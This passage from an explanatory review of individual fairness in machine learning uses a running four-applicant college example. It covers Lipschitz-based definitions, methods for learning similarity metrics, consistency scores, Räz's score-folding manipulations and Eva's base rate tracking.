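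The paper does not classify AIF, but its framework allows a person to have several outcomes, one for each task, so we can apply the test. Take a fixed list of tasks and let β be zero. If no two people's error rates differ by more than 2α, the midpoint between the highest and lowest rates is within α of everyone's rate, and AIF holds. So if AIF fails, there are two people whose rates differ by more than 2α, and no common rate is within α of both, whatever anyone else's rate is. With α = 0.1, for example, Ben's rate of 0.4 and Ana's of 0.1 are enough to show that AIF fails. On this inference AIF counts as an individual definition with *k* = 2, although each person's evidence is a full record of decisions and correct answers on every task. If the tasks are only a sample from a larger distribution, two records aren't enough to show that AIF fails, because the difference might even out over the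 remaining tasks.

The result changes when a definition allows exceptions for a share of the population. If β is 0.01, a lawyer could find any number of people with very unequal error rates and the rule might still satisfy AIF, because the population could be large enough that they make up less than 1% of it. Approximate metric-fairness with a positive α has the same problem, since adding enough people whom the rule treats alike makes any fixed set of failures a negligible share of all pairs. By this test, neither relaxed definition is individual. Ben-David and colleagues make a related point when they call the guarantees of approximate metric-fairness and metric multifairness statistical.

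One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1,000 people are all similar, and a rule admits one and rejects the other 999. Each rejected person has a valid complaint under the exact Lipschitz condition, because the admitted person is similar but was treated differently. But only 999 of the 499,500 pairs violate the condition, or 0.2%, so the rule satisfies approximate metric-fairness with α = 0.01. A definition that allows violations in 1% of pairs can thus leave 99.9% of people with a valid complaint under the exact condition. The smallest change that would satisfy the exact condition is to reject the admitted person too, which would not help anyone.

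There is a reason to accept this weakness: the same tolerance lets fairness in a sample carry over to the population.

Even when a finite amount of evidence would refute a definition, that evidence may be impossible to obtain. Two people are enough to refute (ε, ε′)-fairness if they are within ε of each other in construct space and their decisions differ by more than ε′. Ben could show that he and Ana received different decisions, but he couldn't show that they were almost equally prepared.

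The table below compares each definition with the exact Lipschitz condition under the same metric. For AIF, the condition applies to each task separately.

| Definition | Does the Lipschitz condition imply it? | Does it imply the Lipschitz condition? | Can two people prove a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, ε)-fairness at every ε | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (ε, ε′)-fairness at one threshold | Only if ε′ is at least ε | No, but chains of similar people limit the difference | Yes |
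| Two-sided limit on distortion | No: a coin flip fails | Only with slack δ′ | Yes, but not that a rule lacks richness |
| Approximate metric-fairness, α > 0 | Yes | No: some pairs may fail | No |
| Metric multifairness | Yes | Only if every pair is its own set, and then with slack τ | Only if a set contains just that pair |
| AIF, β = 0 | No: rejecting everyone gives unequal error rates | No: Eva and Finn | Yes, if the tasks are fixed |
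| AIF, β > 0 | No | No | No |

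## How can anyone find out who is similar to whom?

Showing that a decision about two people breaches the Lipschitz condition requires knowing the distance between them. That distance was easy to find for the four applicants because a single number described each of them. Real applications contain many facts, so someone has to decide how to combine the differences into one distance.

Formulas for measuring similarity already exist. Despite its title, *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses one of them, Gower's similarity, to evaluate its method. This formula scores two people from 0 to 1 on each feature and averages the scores. For a numeric feature, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between their values to the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 1 if the two people match and 0 if they don't.

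Suppose the college records each applicant's test score and school. Relative to the range of test scores, 0.30 to 0.80, Ana and Ben have a similarity of 0.6 on scores and 0 on school, for an average of 0.3. Ana and Cleo have 0.4 on scores and 1 on school, for an average of 0.7. Ana is therefore more similar to Cleo than to Ben if school counts, but leaving school out reverses the order, and no one can tell from the data whether it should count.

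### Asking an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes getting the distances from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well and can recognise similar applicants without having to explain why they are similar. The arbiter answers two kinds of question. A triplet question asks whether Ana is more like Ben or more like Cleo. A distance question asks how far apart two applicants are, as a number such as 0.3. Few people have practice giving such numbers consistently, so the method uses as few distance questions as possible.

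It can do so because a rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for distances that are too small also satisfies it for the true ones. Ilvento calls a set of such underestimates a submetric. The simplest one uses the distances *D* from a single reference person *r*:

$$D_r(x,y)=|D(r,x)-D(r,y)|$$

By the triangle inequality, this difference never exceeds the true distance between *x* and *y*. Suppose the arbiter knows how well prepared the four applicants are. With Ana as the reference, Ben, Cleo and Dev are at distances 0.02, 0.30 and 0.50, and subtraction gives all the remaining distances exactly. With Cleo as the reference, Ana is at 0.30 and Dev at 0.20, so the formula puts them 0.10 apart instead of 0.50. Ana is better prepared than Cleo and Dev is worse prepared, but their distances from Cleo don't show this. The college would have to give Ana and Dev nearly the same chance. To limit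 this underestimation, Ilvento uses several reference people and keeps the largest result for each pair.

For each reference person, the arbiter sorts everyone else by closeness, using only triplet questions, and then gives numerical distances to the first and last people in the list. If these distances differ by more than a tolerance α, the method splits the list in half and repeats the comparison on each half. Otherwise, everyone in that part of the list gets the first person's distance. Sorting 1,000 people takes up to about 10,000 triplet questions. The number of distance questions grows with the logarithm of the number of people or with 1/α, whichever is larger.

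The total number of questions is still high when one reference person is not enough. In one of Ilvento's examples, 31% of the population each have at least 4% of the others within a distance of 0.1. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires 156 randomly chosen reference people. Sorting 1,000 people around each of them would take over a million triplet questions, more than the 499,500 pairs that could be measured directly. Even then, the theorem guarantees nothing unless more than 48% of all pairs are at least 0.6 apart. Ilvento offers the bounds as proof that the approach is possible, and suggests that choosing reference people less randomly may be more efficient.

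The main results also assume that there is one arbiter, or that all arbiters agree, and that no arbiter's opinion changes during the questioning. A relaxed version allows limited error in the numbers and lets the arbiter declare a comparison "too close to call".

### Easier questions

Ilvento considers the work of Jung and colleagues the closest to the arbiter method. They ask people only whether two individuals are equivalent, or nearly so, for the task. If a judge says that Ana and Ben are, the college must give them nearly equal chances, which rules out the cut-off at 0.70 because it admits Ana and rejects Ben. If the judge says that Ben and Cleo are not equivalent, the answer doesn't show how different they are, so it cannot limit how differently the college treats them. Jung and colleagues also consider several judges who may disagree.

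A judge can also point out unfair decisions as they happen, without having to explain what is wrong with them. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung, Kearns and Roth, 2018) studies this approach for a system that makes decisions one after another. Suppose Ana's chance is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.60. If the judge objects to this gap, the distance between Ana and Ben must be less than 0.20. If the judge accepts a gap of 0.30 between Ana and Cleo, the distance between them must be at least 0.30.

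To apply what it learns to other people, the system assumes that the distance has a particular form, known as a Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}A\,(x-y)}$$

Here *x* and *y* are lists of two people's features, and the unknown matrix *A* determines how much each feature, and each combination of two features, counts toward the distance between them. An objection about one pair therefore helps estimate the distances for other pairs. The drawback is that the system learns where the limits are by treating real people unfairly.

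*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents methods that can learn a similarity metric from human feedback, hand-picked groups of similar people, or invented examples that deserve the same treatment as real ones. If a bank's experts put borrowers from different postcodes in the same group, that suggests postcode should not count. The result depends on whether the experts thought of all the differences that should not count. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, try to learn a metric for criminal defendants from human annotations.

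In their 2019 work on pairwise fair representations, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum instead change the data before anyone trains a model on it, so that the new representation reflects which pairs of people should count as similar. Their earlier method, *iFair* (2018), looks for a representation that preserves the distances between people's recorded features, leaving out protected attributes such as race. It does this without anyone judging who is similar, so it relies on the WYSIWYG assumption that those distances are right.

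A metric learned from data alone can also rely on the opposite assumption. The experiments in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* compute the average features of each sensitive group, find the directions in which these averages differ, and remove those directions before measuring distance. Suppose North and South have different average test scores but the same average essay mark. This procedure would drop test scores and compare applicants by their essays. That makes sense if the schools are equal in construct space and the score gap is an error. If North's applicants are better prepared, the procedure discards information about preparedness, including differences between applicants from the same school.

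### What the arbiter knows and the record leaves out

An arbiter who has met the applicants may know that Ben was ill on the day of the test, and can then judge him similar to Ana. The method can therefore measure distances in construct space for the people the arbiter judges, but for next year's applicants a program has to work out the distances from their records.

Ilvento's learning procedure trains a program to answer questions such as "is this person within 0.1 of Ana?" and combines the answers into a distance. If a program can learn to answer these questions accurately from the available data, the learned distance is guaranteed to exceed the true one by less than a chosen tolerance for all but a small share of random pairs.

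That assumption fails if two people with the same record differ in what matters. Suppose next year's applicants include two with test scores of 0.60. One has a preparedness of 0.78, the same as Ben's, and the other has a preparedness of 0.60. Their true distances from Ana are 0.02 and 0.20, but the program must give both the same distance. A distance of 0.20 wouldn't guarantee the better-prepared applicant treatment close to Ana's, while 0.02 would force the college to treat everyone with a score of 0.60 almost like Ana. Asking the arbiter more questions doesn't solve this problem. The college would have to record something new, such as whether the applicant was ill.

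### When the judges are biased

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, doubts that human judges are a safe source of distances. Averaging many people's answers removes errors that vary at random from judge to judge, but not a bias that the judges share. If 100 judges all distrust South and place Ben 0.18 too far from Ana, their average distance is also 0.18 too high. A metric learned from their answers then allows the college to treat Ben worse.

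Ilvento requires an arbiter free of explicit bias, but Fleisher is mainly concerned about bias that people do not know they have. As far as Fleisher knew, the proposals for learning metrics had not explicitly addressed this. Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they rely on intuitions about particular cases, and they usually check those intuitions against accepted principles and theories. Fleisher similarly recommends checking the learned metric by pairing it with group measures, which can reveal bias that shows up only in the totals. A regulator could also repeat some triplet questions with the schools' names swapped.

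The arbiter must also settle moral questions before giving any distance. In one of Fleisher's cases, a university has good reason to treat a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 as similar to a black applicant with 1250. In another, a program has learned from a racist admissions record to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism at the university holds black students back. One can construct a metric under which either program satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Fleisher concludes that the definition gives no guidance on which metric to use, though a metric could still be useful for combining moral judgements that people have already made.

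### Values with no common scale

Fleisher's last objection is that for some tasks no correct metric exists. Suppose an admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire. Both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide. Claire then retakes the SAT and gets 1320. The committee prefers Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300, but it still can't choose between her and Bridget.

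If Bridget and Claire had been exactly equal at first, the extra 20 points would have broken the tie. Fleisher infers that some of the committee's values, such as community and intellectual achievement, are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

To apply this to distances, call Bridget *B*, Claire with 1300 *C*, and Claire with 1320 *C*⁺. Fleisher takes the committee's indecision to mean that *B* is at a distance of about zero from both *C* and *C*⁺. But *C*⁺ is plainly better than *C*, so the distance between those two must be larger. This is impossible for a metric, because the triangle inequality requires

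$$d(C,C^+)\le d(C,B)+d(B,C^+)\approx 0$$

The weak step is inferring similarity from indecision. A committee may be undecided between a volunteer and a scientist because it finds them so different. If the metric puts them 0.5 apart, the contradiction disappears, but the college may then give Claire a chance of 0.75 and Bridget 0.25, although the committee has no reason to favour Claire. On this reading a metric exists, but if the values have no common scale, it is hard to say why the distance should be 0.5 and not 0.1, so the choice of numbers is arbitrary.

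Dwork and colleagues note that their definition doesn't strictly need the triangle inequality, and later work includes learned similarity measures that violate it. Dropping the inequality for distances doesn't solve the committee's problem, because the differences between applicants' chances still obey it. If Bridget's chance must be nearly the same as that of each version of Claire, then the two versions must have nearly the same chance as each other, whatever distance the committee assigns to them. Fleisher suggests replacing distances with a partial ranking of similarity, but concedes that the ranking would constrain decisions less and would have to treat all three applicants as tied.

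Incommensurable values are also a problem for Ilvento's relaxed method. It takes "too close to call" to mean that the difference between two people is small, but a judge who can't compare charity work with science prizes may give that answer even when the difference is large.

### Counting agreement between neighbours

Studies of real data often avoid these difficulties by computing distances from the recorded features. A common measure is the consistency score, which *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) traces to a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues. It compares each person's decision *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is 1 or 0, with the average decision for that person's *k* nearest neighbours, written *N*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*):

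$$1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\hat y_i-\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\hat y_j\Big|$$

A score of 1 means that everyone gets the same decision as all their neighbours. AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness, uses five neighbours by default. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) explains that neighbours are appealing for such measures because comparing all pairs is too slow for large data sets. A recent version of Adult, a standard data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, has 46,447 people. Comparing every pair would take over a billion comparisons, but comparing each person with five neighbours takes only about 232,000.

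The score depends heavily on the distance. The table compares two cut-offs for the four applicants, using each applicant's single nearest neighbour.

| Cut-off on test score | Admitted | Consistency, neighbours by test score | Consistency, neighbours by preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Ana, Ben | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | Ana | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The cut-off at 0.70 looks fairer if we compare people by test score, but worse if we compare them by preparedness, because it separates Ana from Ben. An auditor with only the test scores would recommend the wrong cut-off.

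Researchers don't agree on a distance either. Zemel and colleagues used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on all features. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses Euclidean distance and five neighbours, while *iFair* uses ten neighbours and leaves out protected attributes. The same consistency score, such as 0.9, can therefore mean different things in different papers.

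The formula itself has varied. *iFair* corrects what it calls a minor bug in the original. One version of AIF360's documentation gives a formula that sums the neighbours' decisions instead of averaging them. Taken literally, with five neighbours, that formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a college that rejects everybody and only 0.2 to one that admits everybody.

The correct formula can still hide favouritism. Suppose a college admits ten of 1,000 applicants because they are friends of the dean, and no two friends are neighbours. Nearly all the rejected applicants have mostly rejected neighbours, so the consistency score is about 0.98. The ten friends stand out because all their neighbours were rejected, but a better-qualified applicant who was rejected looks perfectly consistent.

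Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025), in *Beyond Consistency*, criticise the consistency score because averaging obscures individuals and because the score is sensitive to the metric. They calculate consistency separately for each person. For yes/no decisions, this is the share of the person's neighbours who received the same decision. Their summaries include the share of people whose consistency reaches a threshold, and an average of everyone's consistency that counts people below the threshold as zero.

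*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* applies these measures to an ordinary model trained on the Adult dataset. With five neighbours, the average consistency is 0.893, but 8.6% of people score below 0.5, meaning that most of their neighbours got the opposite decision. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the average is 0.880 and 9.6% of people score below 0.5. The share below 0.5 is more informative than the average, but it depends on the same choice of distance.

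### Comparing a person with a weighted neighbourhood

The same paper proposes a measure of its own, called local predictive consistency. It uses predicted probabilities instead of yes/no decisions, and gives closer neighbours more weight:

$$r_i=\Big|f(x_i)-\sum_j P_{ij}\,f(x_j)\Big|$$

Here *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the prediction for person *i*. The weights *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> add up to 1, shrink with distance, and are zero for anyone further away than τ. If a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant *c* for all pairs within distance τ, no *r*<sub>*i*</sub> can exceed *c*τ.

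The reverse does not hold, because differences from neighbours can cancel out. Someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally weighted neighbours at 0 and 1 has an *r* of zero, even though each neighbour's prediction is 0.5 away. A person with no neighbours within the limit also gets a zero. Such people make up only 1.5% of those tested in Adult, but about a quarter in a small data set on patients' deaths.

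The limit τ matters too. When the researchers widened it on Adult from the closest 5% of pairs to the closest 25%, retraining the model each time, the average *r* rose from 0.15 to 0.22 and accuracy hardly changed.

A developer can add a penalty for large values of *r* during training. The next table compares this method on Adult with three alternatives. SenSR and SenSeI are earlier methods for training individually fair models, and the pairwise penalty directly penalizes differences between neighbours' predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for people who earn more than $50,000 and one for people who earn less. The last column gives the share of people whose prediction differs from their neighbourhood's average by more than 0.005.

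| Method | Balanced accuracy | People out of line |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Pairwise penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Penalty on *r* | 73.7% | 18.1% |

The new penalty clearly beats SenSeI, but the last column measures the quantity that training with the new penalty is meant to reduce. The new penalty performs about the same as the pairwise penalty.

A separate check measures the average gap between neighbours' predictions, which cancellation can't affect. With a moderate penalty, the gap on Adult fell from 0.262 to 0.233 with no noticeable loss in the model's ability to rank people by income. On COMPAS, the strongest penalty cut the gap by 68% and raised the average consistency to 0.990. But the probability that the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 0.67 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50.

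The two ways of measuring consistency often disagree about who has received an odd prediction. The paper ranked people by both measures, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.36 on Adult and often near zero on COMPAS. In one COMPAS case, a defendant had a predicted risk of 96%. The prediction was perfectly consistent by Waller and colleagues' measure, because all five neighbours had the same yes/no label, but it was more out of line than 99.8% of predictions by the new measure. Whether someone has a case for appeal can therefore depend on which measure is used.

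### Consistency against parity

Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that equalising two schools' average chances can mean treating equally prepared applicants differently. If a college adjusts a model's unequal chances so that both schools have the same distribution of chances, the adjustment has to depend on the school. Two applicants with identical features can then end up with different chances. If the distance between them is zero, this violates the Lipschitz condition, whatever constant multiplies the distance.

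The argument assumes that the metric ignores schools. If the metric corrects for a test's bias against South, two applicants with the same score from different schools are no longer at distance zero. When a study leaves protected attributes out of its distance, as *iFair* does, any adjustment that depends on those attributes counts as inconsistency. Part of the measured trade-off therefore comes from the choice of distance.

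The experimental evidence on the trade-off is narrow. Of the 16 works in the review's table, nine used Adult, nine used German Credit (a set of loan records), and eight used COMPAS. Only 56% have public code, and most methods require everyone's protected attributes during training. The review compares the methods' designs but does not pool their results, so it gives no general figure for how much consistency is lost when parity improves. One method it covers evaluates treatment against the true outcomes, and its designers argue that some conflicts come from biased data.

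Ben-David and colleagues suggest connecting the two levels by measuring the harm to each person and then comparing how it is distributed between groups, which keeps the evidence about individuals. For the college, a simple version would measure how far the difference between each rejected applicant's treatment and Ana's exceeds what the Lipschitz condition allows, and then add up the excesses for each group. With the cut-off at 0.70 and distances measured in preparedness, the excess is 0.98 for Ben, 0.70 for Cleo and 0.50 for Dev. The total is therefore 1.48 for South's applicants and 0.70 for North's, and Ben can still cite his own 0.98.

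### Users, lists and texts

Individual fairness has also spread to systems that choose what people see. *Measuring Individual User Fairness* (2026) applies the distance condition to recommender systems, which suggest products or films. If *L*<sub>*u*</sub> is the list that user *u* receives and *M* measures how good a list is for its user, the condition is

$$D(M(L_u),M(L_{u'}))\le d(u,u')$$

The right side is the distance between the two users' profiles, and the left side compares how well the system serves them. Two similar users may therefore see entirely different films as long as their lists are equally good. This brings the condition closer to average individual fairness, which also compares the quality of decisions, but this condition requires equal quality only for similar users. If a user's unusual tastes put them far from everyone else, the condition allows the system to serve them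 badly.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues find that little of the work on combining individual and group fairness covers language processing. Text makes it harder to choose a distance, because similar people can write very differently. Two loan applicants with the same finances might describe them in different dialects. A distance based on their words would place them far apart, although their distance as borrowers should be zero.

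## Can a system satisfy these definitions and still be unfair?

Fleisher argues that the college can wrong people even if the distances between applicants are exactly right and its rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair. In the example "Universal Rejection", an admissions program recommends rejecting everybody. Like any constant rule, it satisfies the condition, but applicants who could have succeeded at college have good reason to complain. In "High Risk", the makers of a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending first ensure that it satisfies the condition, then raise everybody's score by the same large amount. The differences between scores stay the same, so the program still satisfies the condition, but it makes every defendant look more dangerous for no reason.

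Anyone can construct more examples by making an arbitrary change that leaves everybody equally worse off. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness, much as being born on Earth is necessary for getting into college. It may not even be necessary. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan's objection that requiring similar treatment forbids sharp cut-offs like a minimum driving age, which few people consider unfair.

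How damaging the two examples are depends on whether fairness is only a matter of how people are treated compared with others. Ben-David and colleagues hold that it is. On that view, a college that rejects everyone does its applicants an injustice other than unfairness. Group measures don't help these applicants either, since men and women have equal admission rates (zero) and equal false negative rates (100%). Räz adds that universal rejection isn't discrimination, because it puts no group at a relative disadvantage.

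The version of the condition that compares ratios blocks some uniform shifts. If the college lowers everyone's chance by 0.20, Cleo's falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and Dev's from 0.30 to 0.10. Cleo's chance rises from about 1.7 times Dev's to 3 times Dev's, which may be more than the distance between them allows.

### Folding the scores

Räz looks for changes that hurt some people more than others. The method starts from a rule *M* that gives each person a single score and satisfies the condition, then applies a function φ to the scores. If φ never moves two scores further apart (mathematicians call such a function non-expansive), the new rule also satisfies the condition:

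$$|\varphi(M(x))-\varphi(M(y))|\le|M(x)-M(y)|\le d(x,y)$$

One such function reverses the order of scores within an interval from *t* to *t*′. Räz calls it a folding map:

$$\varphi(r)=\begin{cases}r-2(t'-t) & \text{if } r>t'\\ 2t-r & \text{if } t\le r\le t'\\ r & \text{if } r<t\end{cases}$$

Another, the local contraction, gives everyone in the interval the same score and lowers the scores above the interval to close the gap. The table shows the effect of applying both to the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, when each person's chance starts out equal to their test score. As before, the college wants Ana and Ben and counts a loss of 1 for each mistake.

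| Applicant | School | Original chance | All lowered by 0.20 | Contraction | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ben | South | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cleo | North | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dev | South | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Average loss** | | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **Gap between schools' averages** | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

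After the fold, Ben ranks below Cleo, although his test score is higher. No gap between two applicants has grown. Ben and Cleo are still 0.10 apart, but in the opposite order, and the gap between Ana and Cleo has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10. The ratio version doesn't rule out this fold either, because any distances that permit the original chances under it also permit the folded ones.

### What it takes to target a group

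The fold in the table did not single out South, because Ana lost as much as Ben. A manipulator who wants to hurt one group more than another needs an interval in which that group is over-represented.

Suppose each school has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have chances above 0.60. Another 50 from South but only 10 from North are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.60, and the rest are lower. The fold lowers everyone above the interval by 0.20 and those inside it by 0.10 on average. South's average therefore falls by 0.09 and North's by 0.05, which opens a new gap of 0.04 between the schools. A contraction opens half that gap. In general, if groups *a* and *b* have equal shares of people above the interval, the fold lowers *a*'s average by more than *b*'s, and the difference is

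$$2\int_t^{t'}(r-t)\,\big[f_a(r)-f_b(r)\big]\,dr$$

where *f*<sub>*a*</sub> and *f*<sub>*b*</sub> describe how densely each group's scores lie at *r*. Räz proves that this is never negative if group *a* is at least as dense as *b* throughout the interval.

Within the interval, the fold also reverses the order of all 1,225 pairs of South applicants, compared with 45 pairs from North. If the college admits South's weaker applicants ahead of its stronger ones, it can use the poor results of those it admitted against later applicants from South. This is a version of the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Dwork and colleagues wanted their definition to prevent.

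The manipulation can backfire. If 60 of North's applicants had chances above 0.60, North's average would fall by 0.13, more than South's. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, every function of the scores gives them the same average. The new rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so the earthmover theorem still limits the gap between the schools' averages.

A manipulator who also controls a cut-off can use an ordinary shift. If the college admits everyone scoring at least 0.50, lowering all scores by 0.10 excludes the 50 South applicants in the interval and only 10 from North. Räz thinks the college would probably lower the cut-off too in practice, which would cancel the effect. Contractions are a more realistic worry, since a developer might introduce one by accident while rescaling scores. They never move an applicant below someone who used to rank lower, so checking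 the order of applicants would not reveal them.

### Choosing the features and the metric

The examples so far use a correct metric. A dishonest regulator could instead choose one that makes the condition meaningless.

Suppose each person's record contains something unique, such as a fingerprint or a DNA sequence, and we use the discrete metric, which sets the distance between two people to 0 if their records are identical and 1 otherwise. Everybody is then at distance 1 from everybody else. Total variation never exceeds 1, so every rule passes, including one that singles out Ben for rejection because of his identity. The ratio version has no upper limit, so at distance 1 it still prevents one person's chance of an outcome from being more than about 2.7 times another's.

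At the opposite extreme, a metric that puts everyone at distance zero allows only constant rules, such as universal rejection.

Real metrics are rarely as extreme as the discrete metric, but one that gives weight to many personal details comes closer to it. If hobbies and handwriting account for half of a distance that runs from 0 to 1, two equally prepared applicants can be 0.5 apart. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) describes the definition as shifting responsibility for fairness from the predictor to the metric.

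Räz also uses the fingerprint example against Binns's claim that individual fairness can't deliver individual justice. With rich enough records, no two people are alike, so the definition allows a separate decision about each of them. But individual justice requires somebody to consider the facts of Ben's case. The definition doesn't require this, because every rule satisfies it when no two people are alike.

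### Two proposals without a chosen metric

One way to avoid choosing a metric is to derive it from the truth. Under what Räz calls absolute individual fairness, two people are at distance zero if they have the same probabilities for the true outcome, such as graduating, and at distance 1 otherwise. The requirement is then

$$P(Y\,|\,x)=P(Y\,|\,x')\ \Rightarrow\ P(R\,|\,x)=P(R\,|\,x')$$

where *Y* is the true outcome and *R* the prediction. If Ana and Ben both have an 80% chance of graduating, the college must give them the same chance of admission. If Ben's is 78%, it may treat them as differently as it likes.

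Räz considers this requirement weak too, because detailed records will usually divide people into very small sets with identical probabilities. The sets can still be large in some cases. If only one of 20 yes-or-no facts affects graduation, about a million possible records produce at most two different probabilities. The larger weakness is that the metric treats a difference of two percentage points like a difference of 80. Using the difference in probabilities as the distance would fix this, but the college would still need to know the true probabilities.

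The 2022 preprint of Räz's paper also proposes "Leibniz fairness", named after the philosopher who held that we live in the best of all possible worlds. For a fixed list of people, someone with unlimited resources weighs every moral consideration, including merit and group membership, and assigns each person the right probability of each outcome, which leaves no room for manipulation. Räz compares it to the one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable but needs a key as long as the message.

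The comparison also shows that Leibniz fairness is hard to apply, because it requires a full moral judgement about every person. It provides no test for checking an existing rule, and each new applicant means judging everyone again, since adding one person may change how the others should be treated. Räz offered it as an ideal for practical measures to approximate, and dropped it from the journal version.

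### Would it be better to compare groups?

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), the philosopher Benjamin Eva argues that similar treatment makes more sense as a requirement about groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait a program predicts. Base rate tracking requires the average risk scores of two groups to differ by exactly as much as their base rates. If 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend, the average scores must differ by 0.20.

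The requirement that the scores differ by no *more* than the base rates is a Lipschitz condition for groups. The requirement that they differ by no *less* corresponds to what Eva calls the inverse Lipschitz condition:

$$D(h(x),h(y))\ge d(x,y)$$

Here *h* is the risk score. Eva finds this half equally compelling, since it would be unfair to women to predict that they reoffend about as often as men when they reoffend much less often. For individuals, the two halves together set a two-sided limit with no distortion. If distances are differences in test scores, that limit rules out universal rejection, the contraction and the fold, all of which shrink some gaps. It does not rule out a uniform shift. Base rate tracking doesn't rule out the shift in "High Risk" either, unless it compares ratios, which Eva also allows.

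Eva's main argument against the Lipschitz condition is that nobody can supply its metric in a principled way. A second algorithm could find the features that best predict the outcome, and people who share those features would count as similar. But the second algorithm must also be fair. Using the Lipschitz condition to ensure this leads to a regress, and using some other criterion raises the question of why that criterion isn't enough for the first algorithm. Moreover, many equally accurate models may rely on different features and so produce different metrics. Letting people choose their own metric, an idea Dwork and colleagues raise, doesn't help much, because someone with an optimistic view of race relations might choose a metric that fails to detect the racial bias they suffer.

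The regress is a strong objection to automating the metric, but not to having a regulator impose one. Eva objects to an imposed metric by repeating Fleisher's point about biased judges and adding that people can't choose reliably among many candidate metrics. These objections make any metric disputable, but they don't show that no metric can be justified.

Biased arrest records distort base rates just as they distort error rates, and base rate tracking requires the risk scores to reproduce the distortion. Eva argues that such criteria are meant for judging the algorithm, not its input data, but a defender of the Lipschitz condition could say the same about a bad metric. Somebody also has to choose the groups. If the requirement covered every possible group, it would cover groups of one, and everyone who will reoffend would need the same score. A program could do that only by predicting perfectly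 or by ignoring the differences between people.

Eva then compares the two conditions on the abuses Dwork and colleagues listed. They do about equally well on open discrimination and redlining. The Lipschitz condition detects these practices if the metric places the two groups close together, and base rate tracking does so if the base rates are close.

Of the two conditions, only the Lipschitz condition can detect the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the college swaps Ben's and Dev's chances, giving Ben 0.30 and Dev 0.60. South's average is still 0.45, so base rate tracking can't detect the swap. The Lipschitz condition on test scores can, because Ben and Cleo are 0.10 apart and their chances now differ by 0.20. Eva concedes this advantage but calls it a "Pyrrhic victory" because the Lipschitz condition depends on having a metric. Eva suggests pairing base rate tracking with other group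 measures, such as equal false positive and false negative rates.

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm can satisfy both base rate tracking and equalised odds except in trivial cases. If each is a necessary condition of fairness, as Eva supposes, almost every algorithm is unfair. Eva also mentions calibration, which requires that, for example, 30% of the people with a risk score of 0.30 in each group reoffend. Calibration would detect widespread swapping, but if the college swaps only two applicants out of thousands, the group figures hardly change. Stewart and colleagues also show that calibration is strictly stronger than base rate tracking, so base rate tracking adds nothing to it.

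Eva ends with a challenge to anyone who wants to define fairness for individuals. A single person lacks the averages and error rates that a group has, and Eva doesn't know how to make up for that. Average individual fairness (AIF) had already addressed this problem in 2019, at least for people who face many decisions, by defining an error rate for each person.

### Safeguards

Dwork and colleagues call for the metric to be public. That would expose the problem in the fingerprint example, because anyone could see that the metric treats Ana and Ben as completely different. It would not help with the fold, which satisfies the definition even when the metric is correct.

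The decision-maker's own interests provide some protection, since the fold raises the college's average loss from 0.35 to 0.45 and universal rejection raises it to 0.50. But lowering every chance by 0.20 leaves the loss at 0.35, so this college has no reason to avoid a uniform shift. A loss function can also encode hostility. Suppose the college wants Ana and Cleo instead of Ana and Ben, and counts mistakes about Cleo and Ben double. Then no rule that satisfies the condition has a lower loss than the folded one. In the scheme of Dwork and colleagues, the trusted party that holds the data would compute such a rule at the college's request.

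Group measures detect some of the unfairness that these definitions miss. Räz and Fleisher both recommend combining them with individual fairness, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing individual fairness alone could worsen disparities between groups. In the example with 100 applicants from each school, statistical parity would detect the extra gap of 0.04 but not the fold in the table, which leaves the gap at 0.20.

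### Requiring the right order

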